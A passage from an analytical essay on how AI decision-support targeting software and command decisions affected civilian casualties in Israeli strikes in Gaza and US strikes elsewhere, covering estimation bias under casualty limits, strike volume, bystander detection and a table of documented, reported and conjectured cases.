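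The error grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that explains the effect with worked numbers, the best of three equally good options looks better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 options, the gap is about two standard deviations. Suppose each possible strike would kill 12 civilians and the standard deviation is 4:

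- The lowest of three estimates is 8.6 on average.
- The lowest of 30 estimates is about 4 on average.

Software that compares 30 strikes could therefore find one that passes a limit of 5 without making anyone safer. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If planners try 30 combinations of weapon and time against one house, most of the estimates share the same mistake about how many people live there, so the search will exploit it less. The assumption is closer to being true when planners choose among 30 different houses.

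Casualty estimates that pass a limit tend to be too low, even when only one strike is being assessed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper about language models that help to improve themselves, calculates that when an option one standard deviation too poor to be accepted passes anyway, its estimate is too favourable by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. If the limit is 10 civilian deaths and the estimates have a standard deviation of 4, a strike that would kill 14 civilians passes about one time in six. When it passes, the approving officer sees an estimate of about 8 on average.

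How much this matters depends on how far the estimates reflect real differences. If some houses hold two people and others hold 18, and analysts are rarely off by more than one, a limit of 5 will block the right strikes. The same paper contains a formula that planners could use as a correction:

corrected estimate = average + *h*² × (original estimate − average)

Here *h*² is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between the options. If similar strikes kill 10 civilians on average and *h*² is 0.5, an estimate of 4 is adjusted to 7, which exceeds a limit of 5. Planners would need data on past strikes to know the average and *h*². Neither the US nor the Israeli military is publicly known to have collected such data systematically.

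Selection would hardly matter if Israeli casualty estimates contained little error, but the evidence about their quality conflicts. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine in 2023, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." However, 17 soldiers and officials told Kingsley that officers routinely relied on the crude occupancy model described earlier. Starting in November 2023, senior US special operations officers repeatedly warned Israeli officers that the model was producing catastrophically imprecise assessments. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians, with little or no effect for at least several weeks. The source's claim may hold for some carefully watched houses, but it can't describe the campaign as a whole.

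Statistics can be more accurate than ordinary intelligence for estimating a total. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate monthly production at 246. Intelligence reports had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. Individual errors can cancel out in a total, but a commander deciding whether to bomb a house needs to know how many people are in that house.

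Just Security suggests feeding the results of post-strike investigations back into the statistical model. This would help, but *Naive calibration* (2026), an economics paper, warns that estimates can differ from results because of how cases entered the data, even if the method is unbiased. In the example with 100 planned strikes, reviewers would find that each of the 50 approved strikes harmed four more people than estimated. They might conclude that the method always underestimates harm by four people, although it is right on average.

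To avoid this mistake, reviewers could randomly sample houses from the target list before anyone applies the limit, and watch each one long enough to count the people inside. According to Just Security, the Israeli military could put any building in Gaza under surveillance within minutes. Drones would miss some people indoors, but the comparison would at least include strikes the limit later blocked.

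### More strikes under the same limit

A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not cap total deaths, so software can make each strike safer and still raise the total. Suppose it reduces the average from five civilian deaths per strike to four, but finds enough targets to increase the number of strikes from 100 to 300. Total deaths then rise from 500 to 1,200. At four deaths per strike, the total would exceed 500 if the number of strikes grew by more than 25 per cent.

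In Somalia, there were 2.4 times as many alleged US strikes in the two years after Maven's arrival as in the two years before. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent for total deaths to stay the same, but they rose.

Analysts are also likely to be less sure of the additional targets. They usually start with the people or buildings they are surest about, so *q* falls as they work down the list. Dorsey warns that the speed and scale of decision-support software could increase civilian harm.

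If the number of targets is fixed, faster strikes may only bring forward deaths that would have happened anyway. The number was not fixed in Gaza, where the length of the list depended on a cut-off score and a definition of "operative" that officers could change. Bringing strikes forward can also increase deaths if the rules later become stricter. In October 2023, a strike on a junior fighter could be approved under the limit of 20 if it was expected to kill 15 civilians, but not after the military halved the limit in November.

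A limit on cumulative harm would change which strikes are worth making. With the model's numbers, a campaign limited to 100 civilian deaths in total can kill about 54 lawful targets on the street but only eight at home. Commanders would then have a military reason to look for moments with few bystanders, though there might not be enough such moments.

Israel's daily limit of 500 endangered civilians was of this kind, but Kingsley reports that the military removed it after two days. Officials described the limit as a precaution to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, co-author of the formulas above, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. That is a real danger with a daily allowance, because any unused part expires at midnight. A limit for the whole campaign would create less pressure to use it up, provided that staying below it was never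 treated as a shortfall.

### When better detection saves lives

The case for better detection is strong when it leads people to hold fire. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that troops often used and suspected them of planting a bomb. The crew did not need to shoot at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. Seeking greater confidence prevented the attack. Software that could have recognised the children from the first angle would have done the same, and could do so for crews with less time.

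Such software must also be designed to detect bystanders if it is to protect them. Devitt (2022) argues that if engineers spend most of their time teaching a program to classify military targets, it will not prioritise detecting civilians. Camera settings involve a similar choice. Lewis and Ilachinski note that drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, which gives a clearer view of the target but makes it easier to miss someone walking towards it. US forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire.

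The new information must also be able to stop the strike. Suppose planners believe that each of 100 houses holds two civilians. In fact, 70 of them do, but the other 30 hold 12 each. If every strike goes ahead, 500 civilians die. Perfect detection would have these results:

| Casualty limit | Strikes carried out | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 140 |
| 15 | 100 | 500 |

Under the looser limit, detecting the extra people saves nobody unless a commander decides that 12 deaths are too many. Better detection can also permit more strikes, because where planners had overestimated the number of people in a house, a correct count would bring the expected deaths from some strikes under the limit. Those strikes may be lawful, but they increase the number of civilians killed.

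Three Israeli officers told Kingsley that they could hack a target's phone to hear who was near him and, in some cases, work out how many floors he had climbed. They could also trace the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. But seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time or resources for such surveillance, especially when targeting low-ranking militants early in the war. Better detection therefore helps only if commanders slow the strikes enough to use it, or automate the search for bystanders as well as targets.

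Precise location data can protect a family if the attacker uses it to choose a smaller weapon. New Lines Magazine reconstructed an Israeli strike on a shared home in Beirut that was largely confined to the room where the target was, and his wife and child survived. An expert quoted in the article called their survival pure luck, so the case is better evidence of what is technically possible than of an intention to spare them. In the model, a weapon that reduced the bystander deaths at home from 12 to one would lower the toll from 12.7 to 1.1 per correct target, which is below the toll of a strike in the street.

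Finally, commanders must not cancel out the improvement by accepting targets identified on weaker evidence or by attacking far more targets. RUSI argues that an accurate system with a high identification threshold would reduce deaths from misidentification, while a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Officers would have to keep to the threshold even when they ran out of names that met it.

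### Which cases fit the model

The table separates what the software did from what people in the chain of command decided. "Documented" means official records or public statements by officials support the entry. "Reported" means the entry rests mainly on journalists, outside monitors or anonymous sources. "Conjectured" means the entry is an inference without direct evidence.

| Mechanism | Case | Effect of software | Decisions by commanders and staff |
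|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the moment | Strikes on homes in Gaza | Alerted officers when a man came home (reported); drew them away from chances to attack outdoors (conjectured) | Allowed strikes on junior fighters at home with up to 20 civilians at risk (reported) |
| Mistakes outside the estimate | Lavender | Put civilians on the list (reported) | Reduced the checks and lowered the cut-off score (reported) |
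| Mistakes outside the estimate | Minab | Gave no warning about the old record (reported) | Bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence (reported) |
| Selecting underestimates | Israeli occupancy model | Applied a district's evacuation rate to single houses (reported); made underestimated strikes likelier to pass (conjectured) | Kept using the model after warnings (reported) |
| Selecting underestimates | Hawija, 2015 | None known | Reworked the plan to make the estimate "executable" (documented) |
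| More strikes | Gaza, 2023 | Produced targets much faster than analysts had (documented) | Widened the range of targets and removed the daily limit (reported) |
| More strikes | Somalia, from 2017 | Led to additional strikes (conjectured) | Loosened the rules for strikes (reported) |
| More strikes | Iran, 2026 | Cut hours of work on target lists to minutes (reported) | Attacked about 1,000 targets on the first day (reported) |

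All the conjectured entries are about software. No public evidence shows a program comparing several possible moments for an attack and recommending the one with the highest confidence. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that can alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, but could not confirm further technical details.

RUSI concludes that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but software can still be part of the cause. Without automated tracking, the military could have found far fewer junior fighters at home, even with permission to strike all of them there. If it had the tracking but didn't permit those strikes, officers could have used the alerts to wait until a man was away from his family.

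Investigators could use the records of individual strikes to judge how much the search for confidence mattered. They would need to know whether officers had an earlier chance to attack the same man outdoors, what the confidence score was then, and why they waited. The model's first mechanism was at work if officers usually passed over outdoor chances because the score was too low, but the policy was the cause if they bombed homes even when they were just as sure of the man outdoors. The officer who spoke to +972 Magazine about the system's design also said that the military bombed homes "without hesitation, as a first option", which supports the second explanation.
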